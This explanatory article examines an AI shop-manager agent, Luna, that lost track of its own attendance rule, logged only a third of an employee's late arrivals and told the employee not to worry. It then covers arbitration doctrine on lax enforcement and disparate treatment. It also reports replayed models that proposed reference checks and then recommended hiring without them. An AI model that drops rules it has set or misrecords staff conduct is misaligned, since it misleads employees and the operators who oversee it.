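# When an AI agent fails to apply its own rules consistently over long deployments

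## What happened when an AI store manager forgot its own attendance rule?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as email, a payment card or a scheduling program. Some agents now run for weeks or months, serving customers, ordering stock and managing staff. As they work, they write rules, such as a refund policy, a limit on discounts or a code of conduct for employees, but they don't reliably follow them. An agent may apply a rule one week, miss it the next, and a month later act as if it had never existed, even though nobody repealed it and the text is still in a file.

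Human managers also fail to apply their own rules consistently. Labor arbitrators and employment courts have spent decades working out the consequences, such as whether an employer may suddenly punish a worker under a rule it has long ignored. The problem is newer in AI agents, and there is less evidence about it. Much of the public discussion stems from a 2026 case in which an agent called Luna managed a shop in San Francisco. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it while an employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and recommended dismissal only after people at the company told it to look up its own rules.

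### Luna and Andon Market

Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. It had earlier worked with the AI company Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. For Andon Market, it signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow neighborhood and asked Luna to set up a profitable shop there, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna could go online and had a company card and a budget of $100,000. The shop opened in April 2026. Luna chose the stock (books, candles, prints, games), set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, whom it supervised through security cameras, email and a phone line.

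Thirteen days after the opening, Andon Market published *On Running a Real Business* under Luna's name. The post lists hiring and scheduling among the things Luna controls. Its answer to whether Luna could fire people is "technically yes", though Luna would first work with an employee if performance became an issue. Luna took broken tools and open questions of strategy to "the Board", its name for the humans above it.

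Those humans work for the operator, the person or company that deploys an agent and is responsible for what it does. Here the operator is Andon Labs, which also legally employs everyone who works in the shop, with guaranteed pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

The attendance policy, however, came from Luna, which wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring, according to a summary of The Decoder's reporting by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The policy was therefore a self-imposed rule, meaning one that the agent wrote or announced itself rather than one its operator gave it. Under the terms described in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness can lead to termination.

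A rule's triggering event is the event that requires the action the rule prescribes. In Luna's handbook, the third unexcused late arrival in 30 days requires a written warning. Repeated lateness *can* also lead to termination, so Luna had discretion over dismissal but not over the warning. The handbook doesn't make clear how to count triggering events. If an employee is late 17 times in quick succession, there are five triggering events if the count restarts after every third late arrival. There are fifteen if every late arrival from the third onward counts, since each is at least the third within 30 days. Measuring how often an agent followed such a rule requires first deciding how to count.

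Whether Luna applied the rule on a given day depended on what was in its context window, the limited text a language model can take into account at one time, such as its instructions, recent messages and the latest result from a tool. Months of running a shop produce far more text than fits, so agents also have agent memory, which consists of notes and files stored outside the window. These don't affect what the agent does until it looks them up. Luna "forgot" its handbook in the sense that the handbook was no longer in the window and Luna did not look it up for weeks, although a later search showed that it still existed. Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask that someone come in.

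### From the handbook to the dismissal

The employee in this case was late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally logged six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

The employee was on time for only six of 23 shifts, so the rule almost certainly applied. Even if those were the first six shifts, the third late arrival would have come on the ninth. At three shifts a week, that is within the first three weeks, and a written warning was due then unless the employee had an excuse for one of the late days. Luna's incomplete log had six entries, twice as many as the rule requires, so the log alone may have been enough to trigger a warning, depending on the dates.

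The poor log was a separate failure from the missing handbook. The rule depends on a count of late arrivals, and Luna's log left out nearly two thirds of them. Putting the handbook back into the context window every morning would have reminded Luna of the rule, but it would not have fixed the log.

According to 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, Luna also told the employee at one point not to worry too much about being late. This fits the account of a colleague who had worked at the shop since it opened. He told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, with "a damn near non-entity" for a boss.

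Besides being late, the employee had bought snacks for private use on the company card, ignored follow-up instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Luna had still not taken steps to dismiss the employee when people at Andon Labs stepped in, apparently in July. According to prompts quoted by The Star, they asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit".

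Luna found the handbook and first proposed a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and the Chinese report; TechFeed describes the proposal as a verbal warning only. A staff member then told Luna that several formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended that the company part ways with the employee, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation, chose dismissal and carried it out.

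Andon Labs published its account on August 14, 2026, and *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the dismissal in TIME the same day. The sequence of prompts supports a more modest description than the headlines about an AI that fires people. A middle manager whose superiors ask whether someone is "really the right fit" can guess which answer they expect, and Luna needed two such interventions before it gave that answer. Andon Labs calls the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. He also said that the lab would have overruled an illegal or unethical decision, and that this one was neither, because the policy had been clearly stated.

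Andon Labs is the main source for this account, but it also ran the shop and the experiment, employed the staff, and gains from attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. Still, the details that matter for rule-keeping are unflattering: the lost handbook, the missing log entries and the reminders. They undercut the claim that made the news, and a company trying to exaggerate Luna's independence would have left them out. But Andon Labs' business is looking for failures in agents, so it has no strong motive to hide them, and their inclusion is only moderate evidence for the account.

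The reports contradict each other on two facts. One is whether the employee had received any warning before the lab stepped in. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe escalating warnings and extra training over several months. Goryachev, a commentator who lists Andon Labs' post among his sources, writes that nobody noticed for months. The company's earlier figures fit his account better. Andon Labs counted 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings for Luna and Mona, the agent that runs its café in Stockholm. Yet a member of the lab's own staff told Luna about a written warning. The accounts are compatible if someone at the lab issued that warning, or if Luna's "warnings" were friendly messages rather than the formal step in the handbook. This is a guess, but the figures are hard to reconcile otherwise.

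Whether the employee already had a written warning affects how to judge Luna's first proposal, a formal warning. If there was no written warning on file, the handbook prescribed exactly that step. Luna applied its rule correctly once it had the text in front of it again, and people pushed to go beyond it. If there was already a written warning, Luna proposed repeating a step the company had taken before, and had lost track of its disciplinary record as well as its rule.

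The sources also disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Next Web reports Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus account is better supported, since two outlets give it and The Star quotes Andon Labs' post directly. Both could be true of different months, because an operator can replace an agent's model and keep its name, tools and files. If that happened here, one model wrote the handbook and a different one failed to apply it, with only the file linking the two.

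### The rerun on seven models

To check whether the dismissal was a quirk of one agent, Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs didn't explain why. So between 12 and 16 of the 21 runs ended with a recommendation to dismiss. According to Andon Labs, more capable models chose dismissal more consistently, while weaker ones hesitated. After a user on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not fire anyone, the company tested it too and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of its runs.

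Each model was run only three times. A model that recommends dismissal half of the time has a one-in-eight chance of recommending it in all three runs, and the same chance of never recommending it. Four of the seven models recommended dismissal every time, which is unlikely to be luck, so the group's leaning toward dismissal is probably real. But GPT-5.6 Terra's zero could easily be chance, and so could any ranking of individual models.

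A common objection is that Luna simply agreed with whoever was prompting it. The GPT-4o result weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out. GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing with its users too readily, so if deference to the prompter explained the verdicts, it should have been among the quickest to dismiss the employee, but it was among the slowest. However, an overly agreeable model may be as lenient with the employee as with the boss.

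A replay is also limited in a more basic way, because it gives each model a situation that somebody has already put together and records what the model recommends. Luna's failure came earlier, in the weeks when nothing in its daily work raised the question of whether the employee had broken a rule. Three short runs cannot reproduce those weeks. The results suggest that most strong models would reach Luna's verdict if given the facts, but we cannot infer from them which models would have issued the warning on time if left alone with a shop from April to July. Petersson drew a different worry from the results. In remarks The Star printed, he warned that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and follow goals, and that giving such models the power to fire people may lead to a future that people do not want.

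The search for a replacement drew less notice but gives better evidence about rule-keeping. Luna favored an applicant whose application had several warning signs, including many job changes, which Luna took for broad experience. Andon Labs replayed the decision 21 times across the models, and they recommended hiring every time. The company then reminded the models what had gone wrong with the dismissed employee, and in 18 of the 21 runs they called for checking references before any hire. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references, but it arranged a paid trial shift anyway and recommended the hire again. The models also recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays. If both counts refer to the same runs, the models adopted the reference check and then recommended hiring without it in at least 14 of them. Andon Labs stepped in and required at least one confirmed reference, so the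 applicant did not get the job.

The models abandoned this check during the same hiring process in which they had proposed it, not after months of running a store. A full context window may explain why Luna missed the attendance rule, but it is a poor explanation for this failure, which better memory alone would probably not have prevented.

### Lapse, exception and amendment

An agent can deliberately amend one of its own rules or make an exception to it instead of applying it as written. Either choice leaves a record.

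An amendment openly changes the text of a rule. For example, Luna could have raised the threshold in its handbook from three late arrivals to five, or allowed ten minutes' grace, and told the staff. They could then have read the new rule and known what Luna expected of them.

When an agent makes an exception, it deliberately departs from a rule in a particular case and records its reason, but leaves the rule's wording unchanged. Luna could have made an exception for the late employee by noting, for example, that roadworks had cut the employee's bus line until the end of June and that delays of under 15 minutes would not count until then. A colleague who was late for the same reason could have asked for the same treatment, and a reviewer at Andon Labs could have checked whether the roadworks existed.

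A lapse occurs when a triggering event happens and the agent neither takes the prescribed action nor records a reason. On the available facts, the attendance case fits this definition. After the third late arrival, Luna did not issue a formal warning unprompted, and nothing indicates that it had decided to hold back. Leniency is the wrong word for this, although several reports use it, because a lenient manager knows the rule and chooses not to enforce it.

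Luna's remark that the employee need not worry is harder to classify, but Luna's records suggest it was part of the lapse. Luna made the remark directly to the employee, so it could look like an exception to the rule or even a verbal amendment. But according to Andon Labs, Luna did not have the rule in view at the time, and an agent cannot deliberately depart from a rule it has forgotten.

The employee had no access to those records. An employee who arrives late, faces no consequences and hears from the manager that it is fine can't tell whether the manager forgot the rule or made an unexplained exception. If a union contract had covered the shop, an arbitrator would have had to decide whether the dismissal had just cause, the standard that most such contracts set for discipline. In that decision, what Luna told the employee might well have counted as much as what it had written in the handbook.

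## When does an employer who tolerates rule-breaking lose the right to punish it?

An employer that knowingly lets workers break a rule can lose the right to punish them for breaking it until it announces that it will enforce the rule again. American labor arbitrators call the problem lax enforcement. They developed the doctrine in disputes under union contracts. It matters mainly where an employer has to justify discipline to someone outside the company.

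### Just cause and who has it

Under most union contracts, a worker who objects to a penalty files a complaint called a grievance, which supervisors and union representatives first try to settle. If they fail, an arbitrator, a private judge whom the employer and the union choose together, hears witnesses and issues a decision called an award. Earlier awards guide arbitrators but don't bind them, and courts rarely overturn the result. New York Appellate Digest (2018) summarizes a New York dispute over discipline for lateness in which the court let the award stand because an arbitrator needs to offer only "a barely colorable justification" for the outcome.

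Employers could once punish absence as they saw fit, according to *Absenteeism*, a note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, but union contracts limited that freedom. Most of these contracts allow discipline only for just cause. Mittenthal and Vaughn write in *Working at the Margins of Just Cause* that the employer must show that the worker did what it alleges, and that the penalty must fit the offense and the worker's record.

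Arbitrators have disagreed about how closely to review the penalty. In the 1940s and 1950s many followed Whitley McCoy, who would change a penalty only if the employer had abused its discretion. Almost all now follow Harry Platt, who asked in 1947 what a reasonable person familiar with working life would have done. Mittenthal and Vaughn concede that under Platt's standard an arbitrator's own values often determine the outcome.

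The employer must prove just cause. But a worker who claims that the employer condoned the conduct must prove that claim, according to *The Common Law of the Workplace* (Kagel, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2005), a handbook by members of the National Academy of Arbitrators. This can be hard because the employer usually holds the disciplinary records.

Most private-sector workers in the United States have no just-cause clause and work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. Montana, however, requires good cause after a probationary period, and many government employees have a constitutional right to hear the charges and answer them before they lose their jobs. California, where Andon Market opened, presumes that employment is at will. Unless the shop's staff had a contract that said otherwise, Andon Labs needed no just cause to dismiss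 them, and Luna's earlier tolerance did not limit its right to do so under this doctrine.

### The seven tests

The best-known attempt to define just cause comes from Carroll Daugherty, an arbitrator and professor of labor economics. In *Enterprise Wire Co* (1966), he ruled on the dismissal of a worker he called X. The company had hired X in April 1965 to clean coils of wire rod in acid and reattach the tags that identified them. In June a foreman spoke to X about absences. In July, after X had missed two days without calling in, the company issued a written warning and a one-day suspension. It did the same in September and added three months' probation. In early October three managers spoke to X about missing or incomplete tags, four times in all. On the last evening one of them said he would have to dismiss X if he found unidentified rods the next morning. The company dismissed X on October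 8.

The contract required "proper cause" but didn't define it, so Daugherty (1966) supplied his own standard in an appendix, *Test Applicable For Learning Whether Employer Had Just And Proper Cause*. The test had seven questions, and a "no" to any of them normally meant that the employer lacked just cause.

| Question | Daugherty's answer in *Enterprise Wire* |
|---|---|
| Notice: did the worker know that the conduct could lead to discipline? | Clearly and strongly yes |
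| Reasonable rule: did the rule serve the business, and could the company properly expect compliance? | Strong yes |
| Investigation: did the company check the facts before it punished? | Moderate yes |
| Fairness: was the investigation fair and objective? | Moderate yes |
| Proof: did the company find substantial evidence? | Fairly strong yes |
| Even-handedness: did the company apply its rules and penalties to everyone alike? | Yes, with no evidence of discrimination |
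| Proportion: did the penalty fit the offense and the worker's record? | Yes |

Daugherty upheld the dismissal. He considered proof the crucial question, because nobody had checked X's tags during the last hour of the shift and X testified to having tagged everything. He wrote that he had no way to resolve the conflict, and he asked only whether the plant manager had reasonable grounds for believing his subordinates.

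The union also pointed to the company's booklet, which described a system of three written notices within twelve months. X had received only two. Daugherty answered that the company had issued those rules on its own and the contract did not refer to them, so they were not part of it. Even if they had been, he added, nothing in them prevented dismissal for a truly serious first offense.

Dunsford (1989), in *Arbitral Discretion*, objected that the tests misrepresent how arbitrators decide cases. Daugherty had presented all seven as a summary of common practice, yet three of them concern the employer's investigation, and arbitrators disagreed sharply about whether a poor investigation should cancel a penalty. Many first asked whether the flawed investigation had harmed the worker. Dunsford's example was an earlier Daugherty award, *Grief Bros. Cooperage*, in which a foreman saw a machine operator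 damage a drum by kicking it and fired him on the spot. The operator already had several warnings and two suspensions. Daugherty admitted that this record would otherwise have supported dismissal, but he reinstated the operator because nobody had investigated before the firing.

Dunsford traced this emphasis to Daugherty's work for the National Railroad Adjustment Board, whose referees heard no witnesses and reviewed facts that management had gathered. Most other arbitrators hear the witnesses themselves, so a careless investigation by the employer does less damage. Dunsford also feared that an arbitrator working through a checklist would answer questions that neither side had raised and neglect the one they disagreed about.

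Daugherty had anticipated the charge that his tests were mechanical. In a 1972 version, which Dunsford reprints, he wrote that no formula could yield the correct answer and that there is "no substitute for sound human judgment". He meant the questions to keep arbitrators from being swayed by irrelevant facts or sentiment. He also allowed that a weak "no" among strong "yes" answers might justify reducing a penalty instead of canceling it. This is a fair reply to the charge, but it doesn't support the claim that the investigation questions reflect a consensus. Kagel and colleagues call the tests undeniably influential, yet report that some arbitrators grant no remedy for a procedural fault unless it did harm.

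The dispute has little bearing on lax enforcement. Dunsford accepted that employers must give notice of what they forbid and apply their rules evenly, and lax enforcement undermines both.

### How a rule goes dormant and how an employer revives it

Workers learn what a rule means partly from what happens when somebody breaks it. If lateness is supposed to earn a warning under the handbook but nobody ever gets one, workers can reasonably conclude that the employer no longer cares about it. An employer who then suddenly dismisses someone for lateness has given no fair notice and is singling out one worker for conduct that went unpunished before.

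Dell'Omo and Jones (1990), in *Disparate Treatment in Labor Arbitration*, read 192 published awards from 1963 to 1988 in which a worker claimed unequal treatment. Lax enforcement was an issue in 119 of them, and the arbitrators found it in 88. In those 88, they canceled the penalty 32 times, reduced it 39 times and upheld it 17 times, so the worker gained something in 81% of cases. Where the arbitrators found consistent enforcement, the worker gained something in only 12 of 31 cases, or 39%.

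Lax enforcement may not explain the whole gap, because the cases differed in other ways that the study did not control for. Of the 124 awards in the full sample that favored the worker, only 26 rested solely on unequal treatment. In most of the others, the arbitrator also considered factors such as whether the rule was clear, whether the company had communicated it, and how long the worker had been employed.

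An arbitrator will find toleration only if the employer knew or should have known about the earlier violations. The sample has only three cases on this point. In one, the employer had no specific knowledge of earlier misconduct, and the arbitrator upheld the discharge. In the other two, the employer had known and done nothing, and the arbitrators thought this had signaled to all employees that it would tolerate the behavior. One arbitrator reduced the penalty and the other canceled it. Because supervisors act for the employer, a company will usually struggle to argue that it didn't know about conduct its supervisors saw every day.

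The employer's motive seems to matter less. In two cases arbitrators found that the employer had meant to favor somebody, and in two others they found no such intent, yet the outcomes were the same. Four cases are thin evidence, but the result makes sense because workers can see when a violation goes unpunished but usually don't know why.

An employer can be lax about its penalties as well as its rules. Kagel and colleagues describe a 1995 award, *Power Flame*, in which the company's work and safety rules set out five steps of discipline. The company had largely ignored the steps for years and had issued many written warnings for similar offenses. It then dismissed a worker for leaving without permission. The worker had left, and under the rules the company didn't have to follow the steps in order. The arbitrator still refused to uphold the dismissal, because the worker could not have known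 what consequences to expect.

Depending on the facts, the worker's side may plead waiver, condonation or estoppel. Waiver means the employer knowingly gave up a right, such as the right to dismiss after a certain number of absences. Condonation means the employer knew of a particular offense and forgave or overlooked it, and so cannot punish it later. Estoppel means the worker relied on the employer's words or conduct and would suffer unfairly if the employer went back on them.

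Reliance distinguishes a worker whom the employer misled from one who got away with something. A worker who switches to a later bus because the manager said ten minutes don't matter has relied on the manager's word, while one who oversleeps and hopes nobody will notice has not. An arbitrator can find a lack of notice without proof of reliance, but such proof makes the worker's case much stronger.

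Some employers try to block these arguments in advance by contract. In *Couey v. Arrow Coach Lines, Inc* (1956), a Texas case, the contract provided that the company's failure to enforce a rule would not waive it. Such a clause directly counters a claim of waiver, but it is weaker against a complaint about notice, since workers still see the rule go unenforced.

An employer that enforces a rule poorly can sometimes still punish a worker for breaking it. *Labor Arbitration Decision, Firestone Building Prods. Co* (Areheart, 2023) upheld the dismissal of a man with 27 unexcused absences in about three years. Under the company's policy, four absences within six months led to counseling. The next four, if each came within six months of the one before, led to a warning, a reprimand, a final warning and then dismissal. The company had applied the policy badly. It could not document one counseling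 session, and it gave conflicting dates for when the man had left the program, though his later discipline depended on that date. It had also ignored absences in 2019 that could have supported earlier discipline.

Areheart called the errors harmless because they had apparently worked in the man's favor. He acknowledged in a footnote that they might also suggest waiver and estoppel, but the union had not argued this and he would not argue it on the union's behalf. The argument might have failed anyway, because the company had issued two written reprimands in the months before the dismissal, so the man had reason to know that it was enforcing the policy again.

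On the same day, Areheart ruled against the same company in a safety case. A boiler operator with nearly ten years' service had left a fuel nozzle running and spilled about 40 gallons of diesel onto the ground. The company had no specific rule on refueling. It published one five days after the spill and dismissed the operator the day after that. Areheart found no just cause for the dismissal, partly because the operator had violated no specific rule and partly because the penalty was out of proportion to one act of negligence.

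An employer can resume enforcing a neglected rule without the union's consent, but privately warning the next offender would not be enough. In a note to his question on even-handedness, Daugherty wrote that a company that has been lax may avoid a finding of discrimination by telling all employees beforehand that it will enforce its rules as written.

In 12 of the cases that Dell'Omo and Jones studied, a company had ignored or condoned some conduct and then tried to introduce, change or revive a rule against it. Arbitrators upheld the discipline in only one. In ten of the other 11, the deciding factor was the company's failure to communicate the rule adequately. In one of these, *Georgia-Pacific*, the company had not enforced its rule for more than five years. The arbitrator, Samuel Nicholas, held that the rule should count as a new policy. He wrote that the company should have posted its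 decision for the drivers to read and sent the union a copy.

The same principle applies in Canada, even to rules about obvious dangers. OHS Insider's *Notify Workers of Changes to Enforcement of Safety Rules* describes a sawmill in British Columbia that suspended a worker for six days for smoking near a propane tank and not wearing protective gear. He had plainly broken the rules and had received warnings about similar conduct. But the mill had treated other offenders more mildly, and the arbitrator found the suspension excessive. OHS Insider quotes the arbitrator as saying that if the mill wanted to be stricter, workers and their union were "entitled to notice of that change before it was implemented".

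If a revived rule counts as a new policy, as Nicholas held, violations from the tolerant period should not bring a worker closer to a penalty, because a new policy doesn't normally apply to earlier conduct. The employer also has to use graduated penalties from the new starting date. Kagel and colleagues explain that discipline is mainly meant to correct behavior, so most arbitrators expect warnings before suspensions and suspensions before dismissal, even if the contract doesn't mention these steps. They make exceptions for grave offenses such as theft or violence. In Dell'Omo and Jones's sample, arbitrators upheld the discipline in 13 of 14 cases in which the employer had used graduated penalties and in only one of nine in which it had not.

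### The Luna dismissal under a union contract

Suppose a union contract with a just-cause clause had covered Andon Market when Luna recommended dismissing the employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Many contracts withhold this protection during a probationary period, which could easily last longer than 23 shifts, so suppose also that this contract protected employees from their first shift.

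Andon Labs would easily show that the rule was reasonable, because a shop with one person on duty cannot open until that person arrives. On one day this employee opened it 68 minutes late. Proving the repeated lateness would be little harder. Luna had logged only six of the late arrivals, and the union would ask how the company had reconstructed the other 11. But in the Firestone absence case, Areheart himself pieced the count together from attendance spreadsheets. Daugherty required only substantial evidence, and even six late arrivals in 23 shifts is a poor record.

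Whether the investigation was adequate is harder to judge. Luna reviewed the whole history before recommending dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation. Daugherty also wanted the employer to ask about possible excuses, which matters because Luna's rule covered only unexcused lateness. The formal conversations that a staff member described to Luna may have given the employee a chance to explain. In *Enterprise Wire*, Daugherty accepted similar conversations as sufficient, but only with a moderate "yes".

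Fairness is more doubtful. Daugherty wanted a detached senior official to make the decision, and he ruled out anyone who was also a witness. People at Andon Labs had questioned the employee's fitness for the job before Luna proposed any penalty, and one of them then told Luna about earlier warnings. If the same people made the final decision, the union could argue that they were both witnesses and judges.

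The dismissal would probably fail on the requirement of notice. Luna's handbook announced the rule and its consequences at the start, but Luna then let the employee come late for weeks and at one point told the employee not to worry too much about it. The union would plead condonation for the late arrivals before that remark, and estoppel for those after it if the employee could show that the remark had affected their behavior. Andon Labs could reply that no sensible person would take such a remark as permission to open a shop more than an hour late. That is a good answer for the worst day, but it doesn't cover the other 16 days.

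The company might also argue that it never tolerated the lateness, because Luna had lost track of the handbook. Forgetting is a reasonable defense to waiver, which requires an employer to give up a right knowingly, but it would do little against a complaint about notice. Luna knew of at least the six late arrivals in its log, and the company had put it in charge. No settled body of arbitration awards covers an AI manager's knowledge, but an arbitrator would have little reason to treat it differently from a foreman's, since that would let an operator escape the doctrine by using an agent that forgets its rules.

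The dismissal would probably fail on even-handedness too. Daugherty let a lax employer avoid a finding of discrimination by first telling all employees that it would now enforce its rules strictly. Nobody has reported that Andon Labs did this before the dismissal. How it treated other late employees would also matter.

Whether the penalty was proportionate depends on whether the employee had received a written warning, which is disputed. If there was no written warning, Andon Labs went straight from toleration to dismissal, and few arbitrators would accept that for lateness. If there was one, the company's position is stronger, but still weaker than that of Enterprise Wire, which had issued two written warnings and two suspensions before it dismissed X.

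The union would also argue that Luna had ignored its own handbook, which called for a written warning first. Under Daugherty's reasoning about the three-notice booklet, a handbook that the employer issued on its own would not be part of the contract. But other arbitrators have held employers to such documents. Kagel and colleagues cite a 1995 case in which a nonunion hospital dismissed a nursing manager without the review panel that its manual required, and the arbitrator found no just cause. Luna's handbook would at least be strong evidence of what the employee had reason to expect.

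Andon Labs' best argument would rest on the snacks the employee bought for private use on the company card, rather than on the lateness. Arbitrators assume workers know theft is serious without being warned. One coffee shop dismissed a worker for stealing a can of orange juice worth 58 cents, and the dismissal stood because the shop had a well-publicized and consistently enforced policy against theft. Andon Labs would need to show that it had been similarly strict about the card. On the lateness alone, an arbitrator would probably have replaced the dismissal with a lesser penalty.

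The company could have avoided most of this by sending all staff a short notice, copied to the union, on the day Luna found the handbook. In the notice, the company needed to admit that the shop had not been enforcing the attendance rule, give a date from which it would, and set aside earlier late arrivals. The notice also needed to include instructions for reporting an excuse, the penalties in order, and whether the count starts again after each warning, which the handbook left unclear. Luna's first proposal, a formal warning, was closer to this than the dismissal was, but even a warning would have been safer after a general notice. Dell'Omo and Jones found only four cases about warnings, and arbitrators canceled the warning in three of them.

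A fresh start would not have taken long. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, or about three in every four. If the notice had set a written warning after three late arrivals, a final warning after three more and dismissal after another three, an employee who kept arriving late at that rate would have reached dismissal in about 12 shifts, or four to six weeks at two or three shifts a week. By then the company would have had two warnings on file, both issued under a rule that everyone knew was in force.

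## When does uneven enforcement undo a penalty?

A worker can also challenge a penalty by pointing to a colleague who broke the same rule and was treated more leniently. This complaint, known as disparate treatment, can arise even when the employer has acted on every violation, for example if it dismissed one worker for something that earned another a reprimand. The colleague used for comparison is called a comparator, and most of these disputes depend on whether the two cases were alike.

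### Choosing a comparator

The worker's side has to prove the difference in treatment, according to Kagel and colleagues. *Preparing for Labor Arbitrations in a 'Just Cause' World, Best Practices* (Mora, 2013), a guide for employers, describes two cases in which the evidence was good enough. In one, an arbitrator reinstated a worker who had come to work under the influence of alcohol, because the employer had not disciplined other employees who had done the same. In the other, a company dismissed a worker for having a BB gun in a company vehicle but had only reprimanded a colleague who kept a more powerful firearm in his own vehicle on company property.

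Unequal penalties alone often aren't enough to overturn a worker's discipline. The worker's side alleged them in 162 of the 192 awards that Dell'Omo and Jones studied, and arbitrators found them in 146. The arbitrators still upheld the discipline in 45 of those 146. In 34 of the 45, the comparison was poor, usually because the facts of the two incidents differed.

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from federal employees, has twice changed how similar other employees' cases must be for their penalties to count as a comparison. The MSPB's *Harinder Singh v. United States Postal Service* (2022) traces the history. For decades the Board wanted closely similar offenses by people in the same unit under the same supervisors. From 2010 it accepted broad similarity and looked for comparable employees almost anywhere. In one case from that period, an agency fired a supervisor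 who parked a government car next to a Hooters restaurant, drank there, and lied to the police about it. The Board reduced the penalty to a 45-day suspension, partly because other employees who misused official cars had received lighter penalties, although none of them also faced a charge of lying.

In *Singh* the Board abandoned that approach. It now compares penalties only for the same or similar offenses, and usually only within one unit and chain of command. It kept an exception for closely connected misconduct because of an earlier appeals court ruling. In that case, a participant in a tax fraud scheme had compared himself with its organizer, who worked under different managers.

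An employer can't rule out comparisons with other employees simply by opening investigations into them. After the Social Security Administration fired an employee named Miskill, Miskill obtained the records of eight colleagues. According to Justia's *Miskill v. Social Security Administration* (2017), an expert found that all eight had committed the same or similar violations, and the agency had not yet investigated any of them. By the end of the hearing, all eight were under investigation over the agency's time and attendance policy, and the arbitrator excluded them from the comparison for that reason. In *Miskill v. Social Security Administration*, the Federal Circuit vacated the arbitrator's decision and treated a pending investigation as one factor to consider but "not a complete bar" to comparison.

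These rules would limit which employees could serve as comparators at Andon Market. The staff of Mona's café in Stockholm would be weak comparators because they work in another unit, under another manager. A colleague in the San Francisco shop who had come late three times in 30 days would be a better comparator, since the handbook prescribed a written warning for both employees. But that colleague's case would do little to show that dismissal was too harsh for someone who was late to most shifts.

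### Differences that justify a different penalty

Treatment can be even-handed without being identical. Dell'Omo and Jones quote the arbitrator Burton Turkus, who rejected "rigid, mechanical uniformity of treatment" and asked for consistency of purpose instead. He thought the penalty should depend on how serious the offense was in its setting, not on the whim of whoever imposed it.

The worker's record is the most widely accepted reason for unequal penalties. Daugherty called it the only proper basis for distinguishing between people proven to have committed the same offense. Other arbitrators also consider length of service. The worker won at least a lighter penalty in all 20 cases where the arbitrator noted long service, and the employer won in all three where the arbitrator noted short service. These figures overstate the effect, because an arbitrator who has already decided to soften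 a penalty has good reason to mention long service.

TDU's *How to Win a Disparate Treatment Case*, a guide from a reform group within the Teamsters union, also lists remorse as a valid reason to punish workers differently. The few awards are consistent with this. Arbitrators reduced the penalty in all three cases where the worker had been receptive to criticism and upheld it in all five where the worker had not.

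Two people in the same incident can also be unequally to blame. In a case before the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), an agency disciplined a mechanic after a shouting match but not the junior mechanic he had argued with. The union argued that both men had sworn. The arbitrator found that they were not similarly situated, because the senior mechanic had provoked the quarrel, admitted to being the aggressor and held the higher position. His rank counted against him, although long service usually earns a worker some leniency.

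Some employers deliberately punish only some of the offenders. Dell'Omo and Jones found seven cases in which the employer argued that punishing everyone would have hurt production. Arbitrators accepted the argument in three and rejected it in four. One arbitrator, John Keltner, refused to let a company make "a martyr out of one employee" to bring the others into line. Arbitrators can also reject a large gap in penalties when the difference in blame is small. In two cases about fights, they accepted that some of the workers might have deserved a harsher penalty than the others, but not that they deserved dismissal when the others received brief suspensions.

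The Firestone diesel case shows how an employer defends a gap between penalties. In 2015 the company had suspended another worker for only three days after a spill of 1,000 gallons, about 25 times the size of the boiler operator's. A manager gave two reasons: the company could not confirm that the earlier worker had been trained, and a new owner took environmental threats more seriously. The first reason is fairly convincing, because the company wrote in 2015 that it was the only reason for not dismissing him. The second is weaker because, as Schwartz notes in *Proving Disparate Treatment* (2009), stricter penalties need advance notice here too. Areheart did not rule on the comparison.

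A third party's later leniency doesn't count against an employer in the same way as the employer's own. The Postal Service fired a mail carrier named Holmes for buying marijuana while on duty and in uniform. According to the Federal Circuit's 2021 opinion, it had also fired all seven other employees charged with buying from the same man. Arbitrators later reinstated some of them, and Holmes argued that he should be reinstated too. FEDmanager's *Penalties Mitigated in Arbitration, after an Agency Decision, Do Not Establish Disparate Treatment* reports that his argument failed because the Postal Service itself had been consistent.

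### The consistency factor in federal employment

In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the MSPB listed 12 factors for judging whether a penalty is reasonable. One is whether the penalty is consistent with those given to other employees for the same or similar offenses. The others include the seriousness of the offense and the employee's disciplinary record.

By 2022 the Board thought that consistency carried too much weight. In some cases it alone had decided the outcome. *Singh* made it one factor among many again, and the Board repeated that the nature and seriousness of the offense matter most. Several penalties may be reasonable for a given offense, so an agency that chose a mild one last year may choose a severe one now. The Board asks whether the agency "knowingly and unjustifiably treated employees differently".

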